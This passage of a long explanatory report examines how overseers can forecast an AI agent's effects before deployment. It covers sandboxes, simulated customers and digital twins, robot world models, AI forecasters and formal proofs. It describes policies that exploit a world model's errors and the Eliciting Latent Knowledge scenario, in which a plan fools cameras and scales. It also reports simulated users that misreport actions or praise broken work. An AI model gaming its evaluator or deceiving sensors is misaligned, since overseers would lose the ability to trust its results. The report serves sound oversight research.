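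The false clearance risk for the fixed plan was therefore 100%, 8%, 17.5% or zero, depending on what counted as success. The disagreements lasted less than a second. In one set of five trials, the plan turned a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five trials and the home's software usually did too, but the camera showed the light still on every time.

The simulator was right in every case about whether the lights eventually went off, but the brief disagreements could matter if an agent acts on an early reading. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a deposit, checks the bank balance immediately, sees the old figure and pays again. A simulated bank that updates its balance instantly would never reveal this mistake. Zhan and colleagues tested lights because a failure would be harmless, but the same kind of routine can control a space heater through a smart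 plug.

Other devices had larger discrepancies. When something other than the smart-home system turned on a television, the system kept reporting it as off, for at least about 160 seconds in the two best-measured cases. A door sensor recorded 85 changes when somebody opened and closed the door 20 times. An agent that counted visitors from these records would have got the wrong answer even with perfect arithmetic.

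These results come mainly from one home. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the test in 200 trials across an office and a second home, and found no failures among the results they could judge. In both places, the software for the tested lamps changed its reported state only after the device confirmed the action. The cameras there could not time changes of less than a second, so the researchers did not judge the kind of failure that had been most visible in the first home. The failure rate evidently depends on details such as how a manufacturer's software reports a light's state, so the 17.5% can't be applied to other homes.

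Using a second simulator did not help either. Its results matched the first's in every case that both could evaluate, and it also passed trials in which the camera showed a light still on. Its clock advanced in tenths of a second, so it produced no result for the shortest delays. Trusting only passes from both simulators therefore looked slightly safer, but only because it left out some of the hardest cases.

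Measurements of real devices were much more useful. Zhan and colleagues used them to predict which passes would fail in a set-up they had not yet measured physically, a door sensor that switches a lamp. The passes came from running the home's real software with virtual devices. The predictions were scored by average squared error, where lower is better. In the larger of two rounds, with 96 trials, predicting a 1% chance of failure for every pass scored 0.32. A risk profile based on the type of device, action and check scored 0.09, and a simple table of how each device had responded in earlier measurements scored 0.03. In the first round, when the lighting varied naturally, the table did slightly worse than the profile.

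An overseer can therefore correct some of a sandbox's errors by measuring the real surroundings. To find out whether its agent might pay a deposit twice, the furniture maker could time how long its bank takes to update a balance, without running the agent. It could then add that delay to the simulated bank and run the agent there as often as it liked.

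## Simulated users and simulated populations

A sales manager is harder to simulate than a bank's delay in updating a balance. Developers often have a language model play such a person, reading the conversation so far and writing the next message. This allows a closed-loop test, in which the agent chooses each action based on the response to its last one instead of following a recording. The forecast depends on how closely the model's messages resemble a real person's.

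### Simulated customers

τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 165 tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. In each task, a simulated customer gets private instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets a database, some tools and the company's rules. The two exchange messages, and when the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

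Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in these tasks, with the same agent throughout. They also tried 31 simulators and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The score averages six things: writing style, how much information the customer gives at a time, how the customer handles uncertainty, how the customer reacts to problems, how often the agent succeeds, and how the customer rates the agent afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

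The simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would just ask for help with a return. Simulators also made fewer accusations when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators, so a company that relied on the simulator with the highest completion rate would underestimate how often the agent fails with real customers.

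More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people also scored poorly. In a small experiment, the researchers told a simulator how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human results are an imperfect standard too, because the participants were acting. Somebody who had really lost a flight might be less patient. The participants' judgments of success also often differed from τ-bench's scores. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as passes. So even with a perfect simulated customer, the score would not predict customer satisfaction well.

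### Different simulators and different people

An agent's score can also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that changed its simulator between two tests could think its agent had improved by about 9 points when the agent had not changed.

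The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs of each task with a simulated customer. The agent's success rate with US participants differed from its simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks with the simulator, but it completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

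Some of this difference is probably chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few of the "impossible" tasks may have had unlucky runs. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, who all tried tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was also larger for the second group, at 20.3 points instead of 11.7. Among adults under 35, the simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants in India. An overseer who saw only the simulated result would not know that the agent worked worse for some customers.

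### Tests of the simulators

Because simulators affect results this much, researchers have begun to test them too. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures whether simulated customers follow their instructions, which is separate from whether they resemble people. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average score on 375 tasks ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which of seven simulators played the customer. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions.

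The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and not always in the same direction. It made successful conversations easier, saving the agent about one tool call. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that giving details early was one reason agents did better with simulators than with people. Jain and Sandhu's results make that less certain, at least for a strong agent. The simulators' general helpfulness may matter more.

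A simulator can also report things that never happened. In one telecoms task, the simulated customer claimed to be turning off a phone's airplane mode but never used the tool to do it. The language model that graded most of the faults in this study missed some. Simulators failed to take a required action in 54 telecoms conversations, and 23 of these still passed all of the grader's criteria.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, tested whether methods from four earlier studies could detect faulty simulated users. The researchers planted ten kinds of fault. For example, they told some simulators to approve broken work, to favour one agent over the others, or to pursue a different goal. They then checked whether each method gave the faulty simulators lower scores. Two of the methods detected six kinds of fault, one detected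 five, and the likeness index from the 451-person study detected none. The researchers' own method detected all ten, which is less impressive because they designed both the method and the faults.

Some faults appeared without anyone planting them. In one case, the simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent made the images, while the other supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". An overseer comparing the agents using this feedback would have missed the main difference between them.

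The same study tested six simulators on 351 real work sessions, and none was best on every measure. The simulator with the most realistic overall behaviour ranked nine agents, and its ranking matched real users' reactions for about 26 of the 36 possible pairs. A less realistic simulator matched them for about 30 pairs.

### Individuals and averages

Many overseers care more about a whole population than about one customer. Given descriptions of a thousand different people, a language model can answer questions as each of them. Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin.

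A simulation can be accurate about a population without being accurate about its members. Suppose a thousand digital twins give exactly the same answers as the people they represent, and somebody then shuffles the answers among the twins. Every average stays correct, but a twin's answers no longer help predict those of the person it represents.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most detailed attempts to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers that the researchers had withheld. The table compares its predictions with two simple standards. The survey questions come from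 the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

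The interviews and surveys clearly helped predict people's stated attitudes. Researchers often divide a score like 72.8% by how consistently people give the same answers when asked again, which raises it to 92%. That looks better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale.

The interviews did not help predict what people would do with money. The simulated players chose options closer to the most profitable ones than real people did, and more information about the person did not correct this. If simulated suppliers behave the same way, they might accept a profitable offer that a real sales manager would refuse out of annoyance.

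Digital twins did worse on new material. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between a person's response and their twin's was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for simulations that used only demographic details. The twins' average answers were off by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that averaging the answers of roughly ten real people would be about as accurate.

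Later work has found similar limits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers when given no information about the person, and 53.1% when given a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. It was most accurate on questions that most people answer the same way, and least accurate on subjective questions and for people with unusual views.

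A weak correlation limits how many real people a simulation can replace. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain how to combine a small real survey with a large number of simulated answers, using the real ones to correct the simulation's average error. Even with unlimited simulated answers,

largest possible reduction in the number of real people = r²

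where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. If r is 0.20, the reduction is 4%, so a company that needed to survey 1,000 customers would still need 960.

The twins in this study often differed from people on averages too. Wang and colleagues compared 12 experiments that people and their twins had both taken part in, and in four of them the average effect went in opposite directions for the two groups. The average effects were fairly close in another experiment, which tested framing, or how the description of a choice affects what people choose. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between individuals and their twins was almost zero. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model, so a current model might do better.

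### Effects of an intervention

Simulations have done better at comparing the average effects of different messages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies.

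GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley says its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. Park and colleagues used a much newer model, and the predictions from their best prompted simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects. Those simulations still exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

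Suppose a simulation predicts that a friendly opening email will raise the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points compared with a blunt one, but the real gain is 5 points. The furniture maker is still right to prefer the friendly email. But if friendly negotiations take longer, and the delay is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 8 points, the simulation leads the furniture maker to choose the wrong email.

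Effects that depend on a combination of circumstances are even harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a friendly email might help with a supplier who is short of orders but make no difference to one who is busy. A simulation could get the average effect right and still miss this difference.

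Most of these experiments measured what people wrote or chose in a survey. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, examined experiments on behaviour in real settings. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports an accuracy of roughly 78% for this approach, with worse results for studies about gender or conducted outside Western countries.

### Reactions to a new AI

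An overseer deciding whether to replace an old agent with a new one wants to know how much the average result would change. Before deployment, the overseer has real data only on the old agent's results. It can adjust a simulation until the simulated suppliers respond to the old agent just as real ones did, but the simulation may still be wrong about how real suppliers will respond to the new agent.

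Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how serious this problem can be. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models simulated every participant. The language models' errors were only about 7% larger than those of simple statistical models fitted to human data when predicting individual answers, but about twice as large when predicting the effects of the messages and exercises. Across countries, the correlation between the realism of the simulated answers and the accuracy of the predicted effects was only 0.10.

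Making the simulation more realistic could make its forecasts worse. Li and Ji selected instructions for the models using only data from participants who had seen no message, as a company might use records from its old agent. The method that did best on this test showed the model answers from similar people, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. Another method, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their actions, reduced the error in eight of nine. Identifying this better method required data on people who had seen the messages.

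The errors were largest for actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. The simulations seemed to overstate how much people act on their opinions. All three models were small and inexpensive, and two dated from 2024, so the size of the errors may not apply to current models. But data on the old situation still cannot show whether a simulation is right about the new one.

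GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments is the best evidence that simulations can handle something new. But an experiment that is missing from a model's training data can still resemble many that are in it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar success in one pricing task, where about 62% of its system's answers were correct for people and products the system had not seen before. The study claims only that its method transfers within that task.

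A new AI can differ more from what came before. No training data can include suppliers' replies to an agent that nobody has released, or the habits suppliers will develop as they learn how it bargains. A simulator can draw on many similar exchanges if the furniture maker's new agent writes much the same emails as the old one, but it may have few human examples to learn from if the agent can negotiate with 500 suppliers at once and compare their answers within seconds. Bickley expects simulated respondents to be especially unreliable on emerging issues and fast-moving events. If so, the simulation is least reliable for the most novel agents, about which the overseer also has the fewest other sources of evidence.

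### Simulated groups and markets

Some outcomes depend on how people affect each other, so researchers have also simulated groups of people. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes Smallville, a simulated community whose characters make plans and remember events. To evaluate it, 100 people compared how believable the characters' answers to interview questions were. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists later simulations of economic activity, a job fair, and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas, but it describes checking whether a model can predict survey answers that the researchers held back. Neither believable characters nor accurate survey answers would show that prices or alliances in a simulated society develop as they would in a real one.

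*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated groups with human ones. In the original experiments, small groups discussed foreign-policy problems, such as whether a rival country had caused an incident on purpose. Some groups decided as equals, and in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The researchers recreated both arrangements with GPT-4o. In five of six comparisons, changing the problem, for example by describing the same policy in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, moved the decisions of human and simulated groups in the same direction.

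This is encouraging but weak evidence. Coin tosses would match at least five of the six results about 11% of the time. The human results appeared in 2022, before GPT-4o existed, so its training data may have included them. In another comparison that Zhu and colleagues cite, simulated groups reached agreement on a reasoning task sooner than human groups did. A simulated market with the same tendency might settle on a price too quickly.

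None of these studies compared a simulated market or working institution with a real one. The music experiment, in which eight separate groups could see which songs were popular, offers one way to make that comparison. Researchers could simulate the experiment many times and check whether downloads were as unequal as in the real groups, and whether the most popular songs varied as much between groups. They would need new songs, because a language model's training data may include the original results.

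## Learned world models as stand-ins for reality

Developers can train a neural network on records of what followed past actions, instead of programming a simulator or asking a language model to play a person. The result is a learned world model, which predicts how the environment will change after a given action. Robotics researchers can check these models against reality fairly easily, because many robot tasks last less than a minute and it is usually obvious whether the robot succeeded. For social outcomes, the nearest equivalent is an AI system that forecasts events.

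### Robots in generated video

Suppose the furniture maker buys a robot arm to pack hinges into boxes and wants to compare several policies for controlling it. Real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot study in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. It also notes that nobody can return a physical robot to exactly the same starting state each time.

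A video world model allows a different kind of test:

1. The tester gives the policy an instruction and real starting images from the robot's cameras.
2. The policy chooses a short series of arm movements.
3. The world model generates the video frames that it predicts would follow those movements.
4. The policy receives these frames as if they came from its cameras and chooses its next movements. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the task ends.
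5. A judge watches the finished video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text.

Instead of this closed-loop test, some studies use replay, in which the world model generates a video from the full list of movements recorded in an earlier run. Replay tests whether the world model correctly predicts the results of known movements. It can't forecast how a new policy will perform, because the tester has to run that policy first to get the movements. The recorded movements can also contain clues to the result, since a robot that drops a hinge may reach for it again.

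Among the main studies from 2026, *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues) and *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues) ran closed-loop tests on real robot tasks. Two others used replay. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues) tested a model called HF-WM against real robots, and *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues) compared its model with a conventional physics simulator.

| Model | Type of test | Size of the test | Compared with | Correlation of success rates |
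|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | Closed-loop | 3 policies on 4 tasks, 200 real runs | Real robots | 0.95 |
| PlayWorld | Closed-loop | 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 generated runs | Real robots | 0.88 |
| HF-WM | Replay | 6 policies in the same 90 sessions, 540 runs | Real robots | 0.983 |
| DreamTrue | Replay | 4 policies on 3 tasks at 2 levels of difficulty, 240 runs | Simulator | 0.94 (for rankings) |

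HF-WM's forecasts of the six success rates were off by an average of 2.41 percentage points. Two sets of 90 real sessions with the same policy would differ by about 6 points on average through chance alone if the policy's success rate were near 50%. HF-WM's error can be smaller than this because the model started from the same scenes as the real runs and received the same movements. The result is therefore evidence that HF-WM reconstructs known runs well, but it doesn't show that the model could forecast new ones as accurately.

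ProWorld provides better evidence about forecasting. After the starting images, the policies received only generated images and predicted joint positions, for about 25 rounds per task. On the same 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates in an earlier model, Ctrl-World, had a correlation of 0.33 with the real success rates, and those in Cosmos 3 Nano had a correlation of 0.67. But the researchers had first trained ProWorld further on recordings of the same robot doing the same tasks. The furniture maker could expect similar accuracy only after collecting recordings of its own arm packing hinges.

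Each of these correlations comes from a small number of policies. The rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.84 to almost 1 for HF-WM, 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and 0.69 to 0.95 for PlayWorld. These intervals overlap, so the correlations are weak evidence about which model is best. PlayWorld's comparison also had only 20 real trials per policy, which gives a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so even a perfect world model would not have matched the real results exactly.

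### Failed grasps that look like successes

Learned world models tend to predict success even when the policy would fail in reality. Most of their training videos show successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. If a policy closes the gripper beside a hinge, the model may still show the hinge rising. The policy then receives images of a hinge in its gripper and carries on, so a run that would have failed in reality can appear to succeed. Yin and colleagues found that this "hallucinated success" was the most common error in models trained on data that people had collected.

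ProWorld's results show how large the bias can be. Before its training included failures, the line that best fitted its forecasts was

forecast = 18.4 + 0.76 × real success rate

with both rates in percent. By this formula, a policy that never succeeded on the real robot would score about 18%. After the researchers added examples of failure, the line became

forecast = 10.5 + 0.82 × real success rate

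so the same policy would score about 11%. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because adding the same number of points to every forecast doesn't change a correlation. An overseer who wants to know whether a robot is good enough to use therefore needs the error in percentage points as well.

Researchers have found several ways to supply the missing failures. For ProWorld, they took successful runs in a physics simulator and shifted the arm's path so that the gripper missed. These failures made up 10% of the data in the final stage of training before the closed-loop tests.

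PlayWorld trained a world model on data from a real robot that played with objects for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. A vision-language model generated tasks, and the robot's attempts produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. The world model predicted missed grasps more accurately when trained on six hours of this data than on six hours of human demonstrations.

HF-WM and DreamTrue learned about failure without videos of real failures. Their developers altered the movements in existing recordings, had the model generate several videos of what might follow, and rewarded it for the plausible ones. For DreamTrue, people first labelled defects in about 45,000 generated videos, and a second model trained on those labels gave the rewards. In 160 tests with altered movements, the share of DreamTrue's videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

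When Tu and colleagues rewarded HF-WM only for physical plausibility, it tended to generate nearly motionless scenes, which contain few physical errors, or movements that contradicted its instructions. They therefore added a reward for following the specified movements.

### Rankings, single runs and rare accidents

A world model can rank policies correctly while making many mistakes about individual runs. Suppose it predicts a run's outcome correctly 80% of the time, whether the real run would succeed or fail. A policy that really succeeds 40% of the time will score 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% in the model, and one that really succeeds 70% of the time will score 62%. With enough runs, the better policy will score higher.

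The same model would be useless for estimating the risk of a rare accident. If the robot crushes someone's finger in 1 run out of 1,000, a model with 80% accuracy would show accidents in about 20% of runs. Even at 99% accuracy, it would show them in 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A model biased toward good outcomes could instead never generate the accident, particularly if its training data contained none. Generating more runs would not correct either error.

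Averaging cancelled most of the error in DreamTrue's forecasts. The forecasts for the 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty were off by an average of 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for the model DreamTrue was tested against. But some were too high and others too low, so their average was only 0.42 points too high.

Choosing the next movement requires more detailed predictions. In a simulated test with 90 tasks, Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four movements at each decision. HF-WM generated a video predicting the result of each movement, and another model picked the most promising one. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, equivalent to two more tasks. The gain may have been small partly because all four proposals came from the same policy and were often equally good or bad.

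Long tasks are harder too, because the world model predicts each new stretch of video from frames it has already generated, so errors accumulate as the simulation lemma describes. Ma and colleagues tested models over 40 seconds and found that several began well, but then the camera view drifted or objects turned into other objects. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) also reports that these models still struggle over long horizons and in situations unlike their training data. The paper's training method reduced errors under these conditions by 15–24%.

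Scoring a world model's videos can add errors to those the world model makes. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos from 0 to 3, based on whether the outcome matched the real run and how well the video showed it. It gave exactly the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Another vision-language model's ratings of physical contact were much less useful, as people gave slightly lower ratings to the world models that did better on them. Measures of background stability were also misleading, because a video in which nothing moves gets a high score even though it reflects none of the policy's actions.

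### Forecasting what people will do

A camera can't record everything that determines whether suppliers will accept a new purchasing agent. An AI forecasting system instead reads a description of the situation, looks for relevant information and gives a probability for the outcome. It doesn't have to generate every email along the way, so errors don't build up from one to the next. But the purchasing agent can't act inside the forecasting system, which has to infer from the description how the agent's behaviour will affect the outcome.

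AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on public questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12.08 points. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches the conclusion in its title. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.)

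These results don't show that the same systems can predict what will happen if we deploy a particular policy. A typical public forecasting question might be how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Forecasters can look up earlier deliveries and analysts' expectations, and for some questions they can copy the price on a prediction market. But nobody publishes forecasts of how three hinge suppliers will react to one company's new agent.

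Questions about deployment are also questions about cause and effect. Suppose the furniture maker uses its new agent only in months when steel is plentiful. Suppliers agree to 80% of deals in those months and 60% in others, whichever agent writes to them. A forecaster could correctly predict 80% for months with the new agent and 60% for months without it. But the company would be wrong to credit the new agent with the 20-point difference, because suppliers would agree just as often with the old one. It needs a forecast of what would happen in the same month with each agent.

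It is also harder to tell who is good at forecasting such questions. Metaculus can score forecasters on many questions each season, but a company may replace its agent only twice a year. After two correct forecasts, the company couldn't tell whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky. It could learn more by asking for many smaller forecasts before each release, such as the number of complaints or the average length of a negotiation, and scoring them all afterwards.

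The overseer can give the forecaster a large sample of what the new agent would write, which public questions lack. The forecaster would still need to know how suppliers respond to such messages.

### Sensor readings and the truth

Even a perfect prediction of what cameras will record can leave an overseer misinformed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show after any plan. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. If the overseer chooses plans by watching the predicted footage, a plan that allows this theft will look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

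The AI may represent the theft internally, because it has to model the thief and the picture to predict the footage. So the overseer would like to train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" But people can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. An AI that reports what it has represented about the diamond would do well in those cases, but so would one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the overseer most needs a correct answer.

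All the robot studies above judged success from video, so they have a milder version of the problem. DreamTrue acknowledges that when objects are hidden or views are limited, its method may reward interactions that look right but are physically wrong. In the furniture maker's case, a closed box looks the same on video whether it contains 50 hinges or 49.

One reply is to add more sensors. The company could weigh each box and train the world model to predict the weight as well as the images. That would probably be enough for a robot that drops hinges by accident, because an accident is unlikely to leave every reading normal. Extra sensors are less reassuring if the AI chooses its plans based on the predicted readings. A powerful enough search might find a plan that makes both the camera and the scales give the right reading without the right hinges in the box.

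Researchers could also find the AI's representation of the truth by studying its internal activity. This may work, but a tool that they test only on cases people understand has the same weakness as the trained answers. The AI may also have no such representation. For example, a model that learned only from videos of closed boxes need not represent the number of hinges if that number never affects the video.

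### Policies that exploit a model's mistakes

As with any simulator, choosing the policy with the best score favours one that benefits from the world model's mistakes. Suppose 100 policies all succeed 50% of the time on the real robot, and the model's errors in rating them have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest score will appear to succeed about 62% of the time. Training searches far more possibilities and can find movements that work only because of a particular error in the model.

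*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that was supposed to pick up a box. In the world model, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and trained the world model on recordings of what happened. In the corrected model, the box no longer teleported.

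That remedy works when a failed attempt does little harm. The furniture maker could let a robot grab at empty space a few times, but it would not want to run a purchasing agent that had learned to make ruinous offers because a simulated supplier always eventually accepted them.

Other researchers try to limit the effect of the world model's errors during training. *WoVR* (2026) warns that training in a world model rewards a policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors, and controls how the policy interacts with the model. It reports higher success rates in simulation and on several real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to stretches of generated video that appear to contain serious errors. This depends on recognising the errors, and the most harmful ones may look realistic.

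The evidence from PlayWorld is mixed. Training policies inside the model improved their success rates on the real robot by up to 65%, in tests with 20 real trials of each version. Some policies learned to exploit errors in less accurate world models but still worked well in reality. Yin and colleagues suggest that these policies also learned something useful, and that the exploits applied only to situations that never occur on a real robot. With longer training, however, policies could keep improving in the model while getting worse in reality. The researchers recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training.

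An overseer should be suspicious of a policy's success rate if it was measured in the same world model used to train the policy. A separate world model can provide a fairer test, unless both models learned from the same successful demonstrations and wrongly predict success for the same missed grasps.

### Proofs about an explicit world model

Some researchers want to replace sampling from a world model with proofs about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out this approach. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI. The model checking described earlier, in which a program examines every state an agent can reach, is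 a small example.

A proof could rule out rare failures that a thousand generated runs would miss. But it applies to the world model, and the earlier limit on accumulated errors shows how much can be lost in moving to the real world:

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + 1 − (1 − e)^H

Suppose somebody proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most 0.1%, and that e, again the model's largest error at any step, is 0.01%. Over 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only that the real probability of harm is below about 10%. To lower that bound to about 1%, e would have to be about 0.001%, and somebody would have to justify that figure for situations nobody has recorded.

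Supporters can reply that the model can allow for every response that might be possible, without exact probabilities, and the proof can cover them all. The furniture maker could try to prove that its robot arm never leaves a marked area, whatever the hinges do. This requires an accurate model of the arm but almost no knowledge of hinges. But if the model allows for too much, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful policy is safe. Supporters also propose monitoring the AI in use and switching to a simple backup system if events depart from the model. That helps if the monitor detects this in time and a safe backup exists.

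Andrew Dickson argued against strong guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024. He wrote that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies, whose starting conditions nobody could measure well enough. He also pointed out that a proof about a device is no use if somebody has altered the device, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

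Dickson's objections are strongest for the outcomes that are hardest to predict in other ways. Engineers have good mathematical models of many machines, and a proof about a robot arm's speed could be very useful. Nobody has a comparable model of how suppliers will treat an agent after a year of negotiating with it. Even the specification would be hard to write, because it would have to define an unacceptable business relationship in mathematical terms.

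The approach has had public funding since 2024, when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple. By late 2026, AI had made much more progress with proofs than with world models that could support them. Scardecchia and Yang list mathematics among the fields in which AI has gained unprecedented abilities, helped by practice that is safe and uses few resources, and by results that a computer can check. Both advantages are weaker when AI learns how people and objects behave. The video models in the robot studies can represent cluttered scenes that nobody could describe by hand, but developers have tested the models' accuracy only on samples and have not proved any limit on e.

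## Limited trials in the real world

Recordings, sandboxes, simulated people and learned world models replace the environment with something that may respond differently. An overseer can avoid this by letting the AI act on a small part of the real environment and watching what happens. The responses then come from E itself, and nobody has to know how E works. Real runs can also be far more informative than records of another policy, as in Jajoo's corridor example.

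The drawback is that the AI's actions in a trial affect real people. The overseer also learns only about the outcomes it measures, and only while it measures them.

### Staged release and randomised comparison

In a staged release, the overseer gives a new system to a few users, watches for problems, and then expands, pauses or withdraws it. The furniture maker could let its new purchasing agent handle 5% of orders for a month, then 25%, then all of them. This would show how often events such as late deliveries happen while the agent is in use, but not whether the agent caused them. If late deliveries rise from 10% to 15%, the reason could be the agent or a strike at the haulage firm.

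A randomised comparison assigns cases at random to the new system or the old one over the same period. A strike would affect both groups about equally, so the difference between their results estimates the new system's average effect. Software companies call this an A/B test. Suppose the old agent closes deals in 60 of 100 negotiations and the new one in 70 of 100. The estimated gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the new agent could be slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 10 points, the company would need about 350 negotiations for each agent.

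An overseer can combine the two methods by choosing the first 5% of cases at random and comparing them with the rest. This doesn't require the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a model could run the same trial and learn just as much about its suppliers.

### What a trial without accidents proves

Overseers often hope that a trial will show no serious harm at all. If the harm has probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, then

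P(no harm in n cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ

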